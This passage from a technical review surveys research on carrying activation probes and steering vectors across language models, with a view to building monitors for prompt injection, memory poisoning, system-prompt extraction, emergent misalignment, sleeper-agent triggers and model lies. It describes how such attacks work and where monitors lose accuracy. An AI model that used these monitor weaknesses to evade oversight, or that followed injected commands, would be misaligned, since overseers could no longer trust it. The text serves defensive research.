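Researchers could save compute by developing a probe or steering vector on a small model and reusing it in a large one. Bello and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, and Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584. They fitted a linear map between the two models' activations on about ten million tokens of ordinary text, adding some chat data for the chat models.

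They then computed a refusal direction in each model from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, and used the map to transfer it to the other model. The transferred direction weakened refusals about as well as the target model's own, whether the transfer was from small to large or the reverse. Transferred vectors and the target model's own vectors also shifted answers in similar ways on most multiple-choice tasks about a model's behaviour, such as whether it would agree that secrecy helps it reach its goals.

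The refusal test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. Bello and colleagues also added the map's offset, which is the same for every behaviour, to each steering vector, although the correct rule for steering vectors leaves it out. The shared offset can't explain why different vectors had different effects, but it makes those effects harder to compare.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested more broadly what a map carries between models of different sizes. They ran text through the first part of one model, mapped the activations into a second model and used the rest of that model to complete the prediction. The table gives the loss, a penalty for poor next-token predictions, so lower is better.

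| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When GPT-2 medium continued from GPT-2 small's activations, it predicted about as well as GPT-2 small did alone. The map preserved most of what the small model had computed, but it couldn't supply what only the large model would have added. With Gemma, feeding the small model's activations into the large one gave worse predictions than either model alone, even though both belong to the same family.

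Chen and colleagues also transferred probes between two very small models, Pythia 70M and 160M, which learned from the same data but have different widths. On eight text-classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller model were about as accurate on the larger model as probes trained on the larger model itself. This is good evidence that related models can share usable directions without sharing weights, at least for ordinary properties of text. A closer test would use two models of the same size, pretrained from different random seeds.

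Steering vectors gave more uneven results. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that made Gemma 2 reply in a chosen European language, and moved them between the two model sizes. The transferred vectors worked fairly well on average, but for individual languages they tended to work either nearly as well as vectors computed on the receiving model or hardly at all. They did better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

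A map fitted on ordinary text could likewise reproduce most activations accurately but lose the small component that distinguishes an injected command. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found that features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those related to meaning tended to transfer either well or poorly. A good average fit is therefore not enough to show that a particular monitor will work.

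Bakker and Louizos covered a much larger range of sizes, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the models two-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and trained probes to predict which option was correct from the activations just before the answer. Anchors gave the models common coordinates. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
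|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 68.2 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| 8B | 51.2 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| 70B | 50.5 | 76.0 | 96.0 |

When applied to the 70B model, the 1B model's probe retained 97% of the above-chance performance of the 70B model's own probe, but probes from the larger models did no better than guessing on the 1B model. The 1B probe also worked far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger models' probes rely on distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently. A simpler explanation is that the probes detect which option a model is about to choose. The 70B model usually chooses correctly, so a probe for its choice will also predict the correct answer. The same probe would be nearly useless for predicting the correct answer on a small model whose choices are close to guesses. This explanation would also fit a separate test on several sets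 of questions and six models, including the same Llama 8B. In that test, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

If this explanation is right, the Llama models share a signal for the answer they are about to give, but not necessarily one for the truth. Similarly, an injection probe trained on a model that obeys nearly every injection may learn to detect obedience instead. It would then miss injections that a larger model notices and refuses to follow.

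### Separate training runs from one base

Several groups have fine-tuned one base model in different ways and compared the results. The fine-tuned models start from the same weights and keep roughly the same coordinates, so the cosine similarity between their directions is more informative than it would be between unrelated models.

The most disputed case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets and argued that the models had converged on one direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the cosine similarities in that work were above 0.8.

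Li and colleagues found similar agreement only between datasets in similar formats. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B and averaged the cosines over all layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
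| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The last two comparisons are the most informative because Li and colleagues changed the data's format but kept its content. In one example, a model says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, it writes a function that returns the same sentence. Rewriting the tastes as code lowered their cosine similarity with medical advice from 0.80 to −0.12.

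Some of this difference could be noise. In Li and colleagues' experiments, reformatting a dataset cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, and a weaker effect makes the direction harder to estimate. But noise doesn't easily explain their results for the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the direction computed from the insecure-code run raised it to 15.28%. The experiment covered only one pair of runs, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that removing a direction computed from one run can make another more misaligned, even when both began as the same model.

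The two sets of results are compatible if misaligned models share a direction only when their training data are similar. Soligo and colleagues were right about models trained on advice, but the claim of a single direction for misalignment is too broad.

In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then behave harmfully. According to Tsatsos, directions that detected the trigger worked well across models with different hidden goals if those models came from the same base model, but not across different base models.

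Emergent misalignment also differs from the properties examined in the studies of updates. A base model already represents whether a text contains personal information or a harmful request, so fine-tuning can shift an existing signal. The misaligned behaviour appears only after fine-tuning, and different data may produce it in different ways. A signal for the presence of an injection is probably more like those for personal information and harmful requests, since Dong and colleagues found one in base models. Whether a model obeys an injection depends more on how its developer trained it to respond, so a probe for obedience may be less likely to keep working after further training.

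## Probes carried from one model family to another

A probe trained on Llama can work on Qwen or Gemma only with a map between the models, a set of anchors, or a measurement that means the same thing in both. Several groups tried this kind of transfer in 2026, mostly with properties other than prompt injection.

### Tests on injections and related attacks

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It deals with memory poisoning, in which planted text makes an agent save something in its long-term memory that can misdirect it later. The researchers trained linear probes to detect these injections in one model's activations, then tested them on other models' activations. The signal was partly shared between architectures after an explicit alignment step, and models from related families resembled each other most. The researchers do not conclude that the models process the injections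 by the same mechanism.

Aligning two models by matching the directions along which their activations vary most was not enough to line up the injection signal. This makes sense if the signal is a small component, because an alignment can fit well on average and still lose small components. The texts used to fit the alignment also matter. If they include injections, the fit can match the difference between attacked and clean texts directly, which is easier than finding it through ordinary text.

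*The Model's Tell* (2026) transferred probes between models for a related attack, in which a user tries to make a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The probes use the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a fixed suffix, rather than its activations. A probability means the same thing in every model, so the researchers could train a probe on one model and run it on another without retraining or recalibration. In tests on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 109 billion parameters, probes transferred well between several sizes of the same family and kept substantial accuracy between many pairs from different families. This suggests that models from different families react to these attacks in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether they do so through similar activations.

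The cross-model experiment by Dong and colleagues came close to testing whether a probe transfers between models, but it moved the agents' transcripts to Qwen3-8B and did not move the probe. The rest of the evidence on probes concerns harmful requests, unsafe replies, correct answers and similar properties.

### Anchors across all layers

Bakker and Louizos, whose anchored probes held up fairly well under fine-tuning, also moved them between families. Their method has five steps.

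1. Draw 300 or 600 anchor texts at random from the training data, and use the same texts in the same order for every model.
2. Run each anchor through a model, take the activation at the last token of the prompt in every layer, and join these activations end to end. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, which makes one vector of 131,072 numbers. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers of 2,048, which makes 73,728.
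3. Do the same for a new text, and compute the angle between its long vector and each anchor's. The text now has 300 or 600 angles, whatever the size of the model.
4. Train a linear probe on these angles in the source model, using labelled examples, and freeze it.
5. Run the anchors through the target model once, without labels. Compute the angles for each new text there and apply the frozen probe.

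Joining the activations from all layers avoids having to match layers of Llama to layers of Qwen. This is useful because the best layers for Dong and colleagues' injection probes lay at very different depths. However, Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the activations before joining them, so the layers with the largest activations dominate the angles.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe from one runs on the other without adjustment. Comparing ordinary and anchored probes on this pair therefore tests whether anchors are needed. On multiple-choice quizzes, ordinary probes moved between the two models had an average AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.940 for anchored probes. The ordinary probes' individual scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.695. A score of 0.196 means the probe ranked most pairs of examples backwards, which can easily happen when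 a direction from one model is used in another model's unrelated coordinates.

### Unsafe replies

The task closest to security monitoring was detecting unsafe replies. Six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered prompts from two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled each prompt-reply pair safe or unsafe, and the probes had to predict that label from the answering model's activations. The label therefore describes the safety of what the model wrote, and many of the prompts involved no manipulation.

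| Probe | BeaverTails AUROC | BeaverTails caught | Toxic-chat AUROC | Toxic-chat caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the target | 0.965 | 86% | 0.886 | 69% |
| Anchored, trained on the target | 0.949 | 82% | 0.875 | 66% |
| Anchored, transferred from a selected model | 0.864 | 64% | 0.836 | 53% |
| Anchored, transferred, average of all sources | 0.811 | 55% | 0.816 | 48% |

The "caught" columns give the share of unsafe replies that a probe detects when it flags 10% of safe ones. Bakker and Louizos selected a source by testing each candidate probe on the other labelled models and keeping the one that did best. They used no labels from the target model.

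With a selected source, retained performance is 81% on BeaverTails, or (0.864 − 0.5)/(0.949 − 0.5), and 90% on Toxic-chat, or (0.836 − 0.5)/(0.875 − 0.5). Without selection, the figures are 69% and 84%. These lower figures are a fairer guide for an engineer who has labelled data from only one model and so can't select a source.

The loss is larger at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. On BeaverTails, the share of unsafe replies caught falls from 82% to 64%, even with a selected source. A 10% rate is very lenient for a monitor, and the losses would probably be worse at 1%.

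These averages mostly describe transfer between families, because only 4 of the 30 source-target pairs are within the same family. Those four pairs had an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.808 for the other 26. This difference is small compared with the differences between source models. Probes from Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.876 on other models, while probes from Mistral 7B averaged 0.664.

Mistral was nevertheless one of the better targets, at 0.844. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral scored 0.829, and one moved the other way scored 0.429, which is worse than guessing. If two models simply either shared a signal or did not, both directions should work about equally well. Mistral's activations evidently contain something that Llama's probe can use, but a probe trained on Mistral learns to rely on something else. Mistral gave unsafe replies to 12.2% of the BeaverTails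 prompts, compared with 2.0% to 6.6% for the other models, so its probe may have learned from kinds of unsafe reply that the others seldom give. (The rate alone doesn't affect AUROC.)

A probe's performance depends on the prompts as well as the model. When Bakker and Louizos trained anchored probes on BeaverTails and tested them on Toxic-chat in the same model, the AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.875 for probes trained on Toxic-chat. Changing the model too lowered it to 0.651. Probes trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails scored 0.855 in the same model and 0.796 in a different one, compared with 0.949 for probes trained on BeaverTails. Most of the loss therefore came from the new kind of prompt. An injection probe would face the same problem whenever attackers changed their methods, even on the same model.

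When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear probe with a more flexible one, a small neural network, the average AUROC on other models fell to 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. The network was sensitive to differences between models in the typical size and spread of the angles. Rescaling the angles with the target model's own anchors, which needs no labels, raised the scores to 0.765 and 0.780. The same correction changed the linear probes' scores by only about 0.01.

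### Quiz answers and mathematics

Anchored probes transferred best between models when they predicted which answer a model was about to choose on a quiz. These probes kept 99% of their above-chance performance, while probes for the correct answer kept 91%. Probes for the correct answer may be detecting the model's choice instead, as seems possible for the Llama models of different sizes. If so, the 91% result may largely follow from the 99% result.

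The main exception fits this explanation. Llama 3.2 3B answered only 55.8% of two-option questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Probes trained on the other five models to detect the correct answer averaged 0.464 when applied to Llama 3.2 3B, although a probe trained on Llama 3.2 3B itself worked well.

For mathematics, Bakker and Louizos used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo-3 7B and Gemma-3 12B. The probes used activations from the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. Transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 for anchored probes trained on the target and 0.779 for ordinary ones.

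This result is impressive, but the probe may only be estimating how difficult each problem is. Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so such a probe would predict success in all four models without detecting anything about how a particular solution is going. A classifier trained only on the text of the problems would show how much of the 0.780 comes from difficulty.

### The failures on Gemma and gpt-oss

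Bakker and Louizos then fixed their probes and tried them on models from families outside the original groups. These are the results for unsafe replies and mathematics, with a selected source in each case:

| Target | Task | Own probe | Transferred | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | BeaverTails | 0.951 | 0.792 | 65% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Toxic-chat | 0.896 | 0.876 | 95% |
| Gemma-3 12B | BeaverTails | 0.856 | 0.630 | 37% |
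| Gemma-3 12B | Toxic-chat | 0.869 | 0.726 | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.575 | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Toxic-chat | 0.731 | 0.669 | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics | 0.787 | 0.524 | 8% |

Transfer failed most clearly on mathematics for gpt-oss. A probe trained on gpt-oss itself predicted correct solutions about as well as such probes do elsewhere, so the information was available, but the transferred probe could hardly use it. Bakker and Louizos note that gpt-oss was the only mixture-of-experts model in this test, which means it sends each token through a few of many alternative blocks of weights. They can't separate the effect of this from that of its other differences in design and training.

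The BeaverTails figures are much less certain. The newer models rarely gave unsafe replies, at rates of 1.0% for OLMo, 1.5% for gpt-oss and 4.8% for Gemma. In a test set of 200 prompts, that means about two, three and ten unsafe replies. One of the three OLMo runs produced none, so its AUROC was undefined. The standard error for gpt-oss was 0.126, larger than the gap between its score and chance.

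Gemma-3 12B and gpt-oss are not generally incompatible with the other models. Probes for the correct quiz answer reached 0.936 on Gemma and 0.944 on gpt-oss, slightly better than the average within the original group. Sadeghi and Becker's linear maps also carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment into Gemma with little loss. Unlike anchors, a fitted map can correct for uneven stretching between two models, so some of the failures on Gemma may come from using anchors. Moving the same unsafe-reply probes into Gemma with both methods would test this.

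### Directions compared through anchors

Gemma also differed from the other models in an earlier study of ten properties in five families. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) used anchors to compare directions as well as activations. For each model, they centered the activations of 300 anchors by subtracting their average. They then computed the direction for a property as a difference between mean activations, such as those for harmful and harmless requests, and took its cosine with each centered anchor activation. This gives a list of 300 cosines for each property in each model.

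For the same property, the lists from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 had an average cosine of 0.79 with one another and 0.19 with the lists from Gemma 2 9B. Kim and Han also trained probes on the anchor descriptions of activations, using labelled examples from four of the families, and tested them on the fifth. The average AUROC was 0.95 when the test family was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.74 when it was Gemma.

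| Property | Cosine among the four | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC, the four | AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Toxic comment | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics problem | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Factual question | 0.71 to 0.93 | −0.14 to −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
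| Positive sentiment | 0.59 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Anger | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Kim and Han call the property in the top row "refusal", but it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them.

Probes can transfer well between families even when the cosines are low. Gemma's direction for factual questions points slightly away from the others, yet probes from the other four families reach an AUROC of 0.83 on it. Probes trained only on Gemma also transfer well, averaging 0.922 on Mistral, close to the averages for probes trained only on Llama (0.938) or Qwen (0.951). A learned probe can weight the 300 anchor coordinates freely, so it may find a usable combination even when the mean differences point in different directions. Gemma's cosine of 0.19 therefore doesn't mean that it encodes these properties in a way that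 prevents transfer.

The high cosines among the other four also need caution. Comparing directions through anchors gives extra weight to whatever distinguishes the anchors most. Suppose a model's four anchors are (0.99, 0.14), (0.99, −0.14), (−0.99, 0.14) and (−0.99, −0.14), which differ almost entirely along the first axis. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28. But the lists of their cosines with the four anchors have a cosine of 0.93, because the anchors vary little along the second axis, where the two directions differ. The injection signal in *Hidden in Memory* was easy to overlook in the same way, since the directions of greatest variation didn't align it.

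Kim and Han also used one layer per model, chosen to maximise the cosine between families. This pushes up the 0.79 and requires labelled examples from the model being treated as new. Their AUROCs don't seem to depend on this choice, however. When they used the same relative depth in every model, the average AUROC over all five families was between 0.89 and 0.91 at every depth they tried from the halfway point on, compared with 0.90 for the chosen layers.

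The choice of layers may even have lowered Gemma's accuracy. In a harder test, where a probe had to identify which of the ten properties a text belonged to, accuracy on Gemma was 0.16, close to the 0.10 expected from guessing. When every model was read five-eighths of the way through its layers, average accuracy across the five families rose from 0.70 to 0.74, and the standard deviation between them fell from 0.27 to 0.18. Gemma's layer was the same in both cases, so matching the other models' depth to it probably helped.

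### One shared space for several models

A more elaborate approach is to train a common space and map every model's activations into it. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, call theirs the Universal Activation Bus. Each model has its own linear encoder and decoder, and all the models share two small neural networks. Together, these convert a model's activations into vectors of 3,072 numbers and back.

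The researchers trained the system with Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B on about 1.4 million passages of unlabelled text. They cut each passage at a point where all the tokenizers had a boundary. The training rewarded the system for reconstructing a model's activation from its own vector in the shared space, for reconstructing it from another model's vector, and for placing the models' vectors for the same text close together. The researchers then froze everything and added OLMo-2 7B by fitting only its own encoder and decoder.

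Probes for nine properties, trained on labelled examples from the four original models together, had an average AUROC of 0.966 on those models, about the same as separate probes trained on each model's own activations (0.963). This shows that one set of weights can work for four models, but it doesn't test transfer, because the training data included examples from all four. It included none from OLMo, and the same probes scored 0.959 there. On OLMo, the score for harmful requests was 0.970. The largest drop was for social bias, from 0.956–0.988 on the original models to 0.853 on OLMo.

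Directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.815 in the shared space, compared with −0.014 for different properties. The comparison with different properties is a useful control. But the training pulls different models' vectors for the same text together. If this training succeeds, the difference between the mean vectors of any two groups of texts will be similar in every model, even if the groups are random. The result therefore shows mainly that the alignment carried over to new kinds of text.

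Kim and colleagues also screened the models beforehand. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B, used it to predict Llama's activation for a text, and checked whether the prediction was closest to the right text among 4,096. This worked 98.6% to 99.6% of the time for Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo, but only 0.1% to 4.7% of the time for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral 7B, Yi-1.5 6B and Apertus 8B, which the researchers left out. The 0.959 is therefore a result for one new model that had already passed this compatibility test. They later attached ten more models, but these came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families.

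The rejections are hard to interpret. In Kim and Han's study, Mistral and a larger Phi model were in the group that agreed closely, and Bakker and Louizos moved quiz probes between Llama and Mistral with little loss. Sadeghi and Becker fitted useful maps into a larger Gemma 3. A model that fails this screen may still share a signal that another method can find. No candidate fell between 5% and 98%, which also suggests a specific obstacle, such as a few extreme numbers in some models' activations, more than a gradual difference in how models represent text.

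The screen is useful to engineers because it needs no labels. It could at least identify models for which this kind of shared space won't work. Adding a model to the space also takes fairly little data, since OLMo reached 99.6% on a similar matching test there with only 10,000 passages.

### Similar layouts, different directions

Models can also be compared without moving a probe. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matched length through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They took the layer in each model where the two groups were furthest apart, then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how the 1,000 prompts were laid out in different models. Every pair of models, including the pairs with Gemma, was more similar than in any run with the prompts shuffled (p < 0.001).

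Shuffling is a weak control for testing whether the two models share a harmfulness signal. It breaks every correspondence between their prompts at once, so similarity due to topic, wording or writing style would also exceed the shuffled baseline. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so they differ in other ways that any language model would detect.

The models also differed in ways that matter for monitors and interventions. Their separation peaked at different depths. Lee and colleagues also removed single directions from the activations. Refusals fell most in Llama when they removed the main axis of variation, and most in Qwen when they removed the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. They state that the similarity between the models does not identify a universal refusal direction.

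Bakker and Louizos also ran a stricter test of whether the layouts are similar. They hid the identities of their 600 anchors and had an algorithm match them between two models using only the distances among them. For models from different families, it correctly matched 10.3% of the BeaverTails anchors and 5.3% of the Toxic-chat anchors, compared with less than 0.2% for random matching. Probes that used the recovered matches scored 0.789 on BeaverTails and 0.688 on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.784 and 0.846 for probes that used the true matches. Different families therefore arrange these texts in similar ways, and probes can use that similarity.

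Agreement between two models' anchor layouts doesn't show which probes will transfer. Across 90 combinations of models, data and runs, its rank correlation with the transferred probes' AUROC was only 0.15, and the confidence interval included zero. CKA did not predict transfer reliably either. An engineer with no labels from the new model can confirm that its overall layout resembles the old model's and still not know whether a particular monitor will work.

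### What the text alone would give away

A classifier that uses only the text transfers perfectly between models, since its score for a text doesn't depend on the model. In *BASIS*, the text-only injection detector PromptGuard had an AUROC between 0.773 and 0.999, depending on the task, and these figures were the same for all six models. A transferred probe that scores 0.95 is therefore impressive only if the text alone isn't enough to classify the examples correctly.

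In several of the cross-family tests, the probes probably detect differences between the text collections as well as the property being tested. Kim and Han took their toxic examples from online comments and their non-toxic examples from news articles. They also compared mathematics problems with exam questions on other subjects, and factual exam questions with opinion surveys. The average AUROC on the four agreeing families was 0.985 for the four properties whose positive and negative examples came from different collections, and 0.92 for the six whose examples came from the same collection. For anger against joy, it was only 0.77.

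The probe for harmful requests also did worse on some harder comparisons. On JailbreakBench, where the harmless requests include borderline ones such as a story about a character who uses heroin, its AUROC was 0.81 on average and 0.70 on Mistral. But it reached 0.96 on XSTest, where harmless requests contain alarming words, so such words don't always make it fail.

Kim and colleagues used mostly the same collections. Their sycophancy examples came from conversations containing "are you sure?" and their negatives from ordinary questions, so a search for that phrase might match the probe's perfect 1.000. They did train a simple classifier on words and word pairs to identify which of the nine properties a text belonged to. It was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the transferred probe on OLMo and 11.1% for guessing. The advantage from using activations may be smaller than this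 gap of 16 percentage points, because the probe had more training texts (900 against 540) and a modern text classifier would presumably beat one that counts words.

A probe can also separate lies from honest answers by prompt length. *Rift* (2026) transferred linear probes for a model's own lies from one model family to another. The prompts that produced lies averaged 72.9 tokens, and the honest ones averaged 42.8. After the honest prompts were padded to equal length, a probe trained on English lies still detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Across model families, the same control gave mixed results and left Phi-3 unresolved. *Rift* describes the transfer between families as partly entangled with prompt structure.

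The labels for unsafe replies came from Llama Guard, which takes only the text as input, so Llama Guard itself would score perfectly on this task. Probes can use less compute than Llama Guard, but their results on this task can't show that activations contain information the text lacks.

Similarly, whether a text contains an injected command depends only on the text. A transferred probe for it therefore does the same job as detectors like PromptGuard, and the fair comparison is with a text classifier trained on the same labelled examples. Whether an agent is about to obey the command also depends on the model, since two models can read the same email and act differently. The closest model-dependent case in these experiments is the choice of a quiz answer, and probes for that choice transferred between families almost without loss. However, a quiz answer is a single letter that the model is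 about to write, whereas an agent may take several steps to carry out an injected command.

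## Steering vectors carried from one model family to another

A probe that transfers from Llama to Gemma can detect a signal that Gemma doesn't use. To test whether Gemma uses the signal, an engineer can transfer a steering vector from Llama, add it to Gemma's activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

Adding a large vector in almost any direction disturbs a model and can change its output, so researchers usually repeat the test with a random vector of the same length. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the transferred steering vector, so it barely moves activations in that vector's direction. If the random vector works about as well as the transferred one, the effect probably has little to do with the transferred vector's direction.

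Researchers who moved steering vectors between model families mostly studied refusal, truthfulness, sentiment or misaligned behaviour. The best evidence on prompt injection comes from steering within single models.

### Steering against injections inside one model

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether models distinguish an instruction from the same words supplied as data. Some prompts asked the model to carry out a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", and others asked it to summarise a note containing the command. Probes separated the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.918 in Llama 3.1 8B, even when quotation marks went with one role in training and the other in testing. A classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and format scored 0.508.

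They then looked for the layers where this role direction affects what Qwen does. They used 100 pairs of prompts, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. At the last token of the calculator prompt, they replaced only the part of the activation along the role direction with the matching part from the weather prompt. At layers 18 to 22, this switched Qwen to the weather tool in 82% to 98% of cases. At layers 8 to 16 it never did, although probes could already decode the role there. Replacing everything except that part at the later layers switched the tool in only 4% to 7% of cases.

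However, the two prompts in each of these pairs are both instructions, and they differ in the tool they call for. The role direction came from prompt pairs in which one version leads to a calculation and the other to a summary, so it may partly encode the action Qwen is about to take. Yu and colleagues claim only that Qwen's choice is sensitive to the direction. They leave open how Qwen uses it when nobody edits the activations.

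Steering along the role direction did little against realistic attacks. On 240 attacked conversations from AgentDojo's Slack environment, 34.6% of attacks on Qwen succeeded, and steering along the role direction or a random one barely changed that rate. Steering with the difference between conversations where the agent obeyed an injection and those where it resisted lowered the rate to 21.2%. In Llama, a direction computed the same way lowered the rate from 32.5% to 19.5%. The role direction lowered it only to 31.6%, and a random one to 32.1%. Because the direction that helped was computed from the outcomes of attacks, it may have more to do with obeying an injection than with noticing one.

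Its effect also depended on where Yu and colleagues applied it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in another 96 conversations per model.

| Position of the edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Just before the agent acts | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Across the injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| A random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

These Qwen figures are for layer 20. When the researchers edited layer 24 instead, just before the agent acted, 54.2% of attacks succeeded. Most of the difference came from conversations with three or more steps, where success rose from 38.6% to 84.1%. An edit at one token leaves the injected command intact elsewhere in the conversation, and Qwen may use it again in later layers. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 brought the rate back down to 32.3%, which fits this explanation.

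The directions were also specific to the route of the attack. One computed from tool outputs in controlled tests lowered the success rate of similar attacks from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely affected attacks that arrived through Slack or the agent's stored memory. The directions for Slack and memory also worked mainly on their own kind of attack. These results all came from one model. One of these vectors could fail in Llama because it was used at the wrong layer or token, or on the wrong type of attack, even if the two models shared a signal.

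### Vectors moved through learned maps

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to transfer steering vectors among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Some vectors affected whether a model refused harmful prompts. Others removed backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The researchers report that the transferred vectors changed outputs predictably and that vectors from small models could be used to steer larger ones.

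*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used a crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of features for two models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. To translate a vector from Llama to Qwen, the researchers computed its cosine with each feature's Llama vector, then averaged the features' Qwen vectors, weighted by those cosines. A sycophancy vector translated this way affected Qwen's behavior much as the original had affected Llama's.

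These results show that a vector from one family can change another family's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker asked how much of the effect remains after the transfer, and whether probes transfer better. They moved vectors and probes, each by its correct rule, between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested all six ordered pairs of models on both truthfulness and sentiment, which gave 12 comparisons.

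They also controlled for how much each vector disturbed the model. They measured how far each vector shifted the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, then compared vectors at strengths that produced equal shifts, so that no vector could score better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one, and for sentiment, the odds of positive words against negative ones. Both measures can go up or down, so general disturbance is less likely to be mistaken for successful steering.

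Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the model's own vector. The vector kept less than the matching probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation between groups instead of AUROC, the probe still kept more in nine of the 12.

The 11 out of 12 result is weaker evidence for a general rule than it seems. Before running the experiment, the researchers defined strong sharing as a ratio of at least 0.8 and weak sharing as a ratio below 0.5. Nine comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between those values. Two sentiment vectors moved into Qwen met the standard for strong sharing in both roles. The 12 comparisons also use the same three models, so they are not independent.

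The lower steering ratios have at least two possible explanations. Models may agree more about how they represent truth or sentiment than about how those representations affect their output, or the maps may lose more of the information required for steering. Sadeghi and Becker accept that the maps could account for part of the loss. Probing and steering also work best with different directions even within a single model. In each model, the best probe direction for truthfulness steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean-difference direction when side effects were equal.

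A third test used steering to make a model more likely to answer "I don't know", and this one included random directions. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer and seldom repeated it, its own vector raised such replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, or 16%, 30% and 6% of the effect of the model's own vector. Vectors from other families achieved 30% to 79% of that effect. Most transferred vectors probably did better than chance, but the weakest did no better than a random direction in Qwen.

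### Rotations and the choice of layers

Murphy and Brostow have the best evidence that a vector transferred from one model family can have a specific effect in another, though only for single words. For example, a vector for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" and have less effect on "carburetor". They added a word's transferred vector to a model, recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and compared this pattern with the one produced by the model's own vector for the same word.

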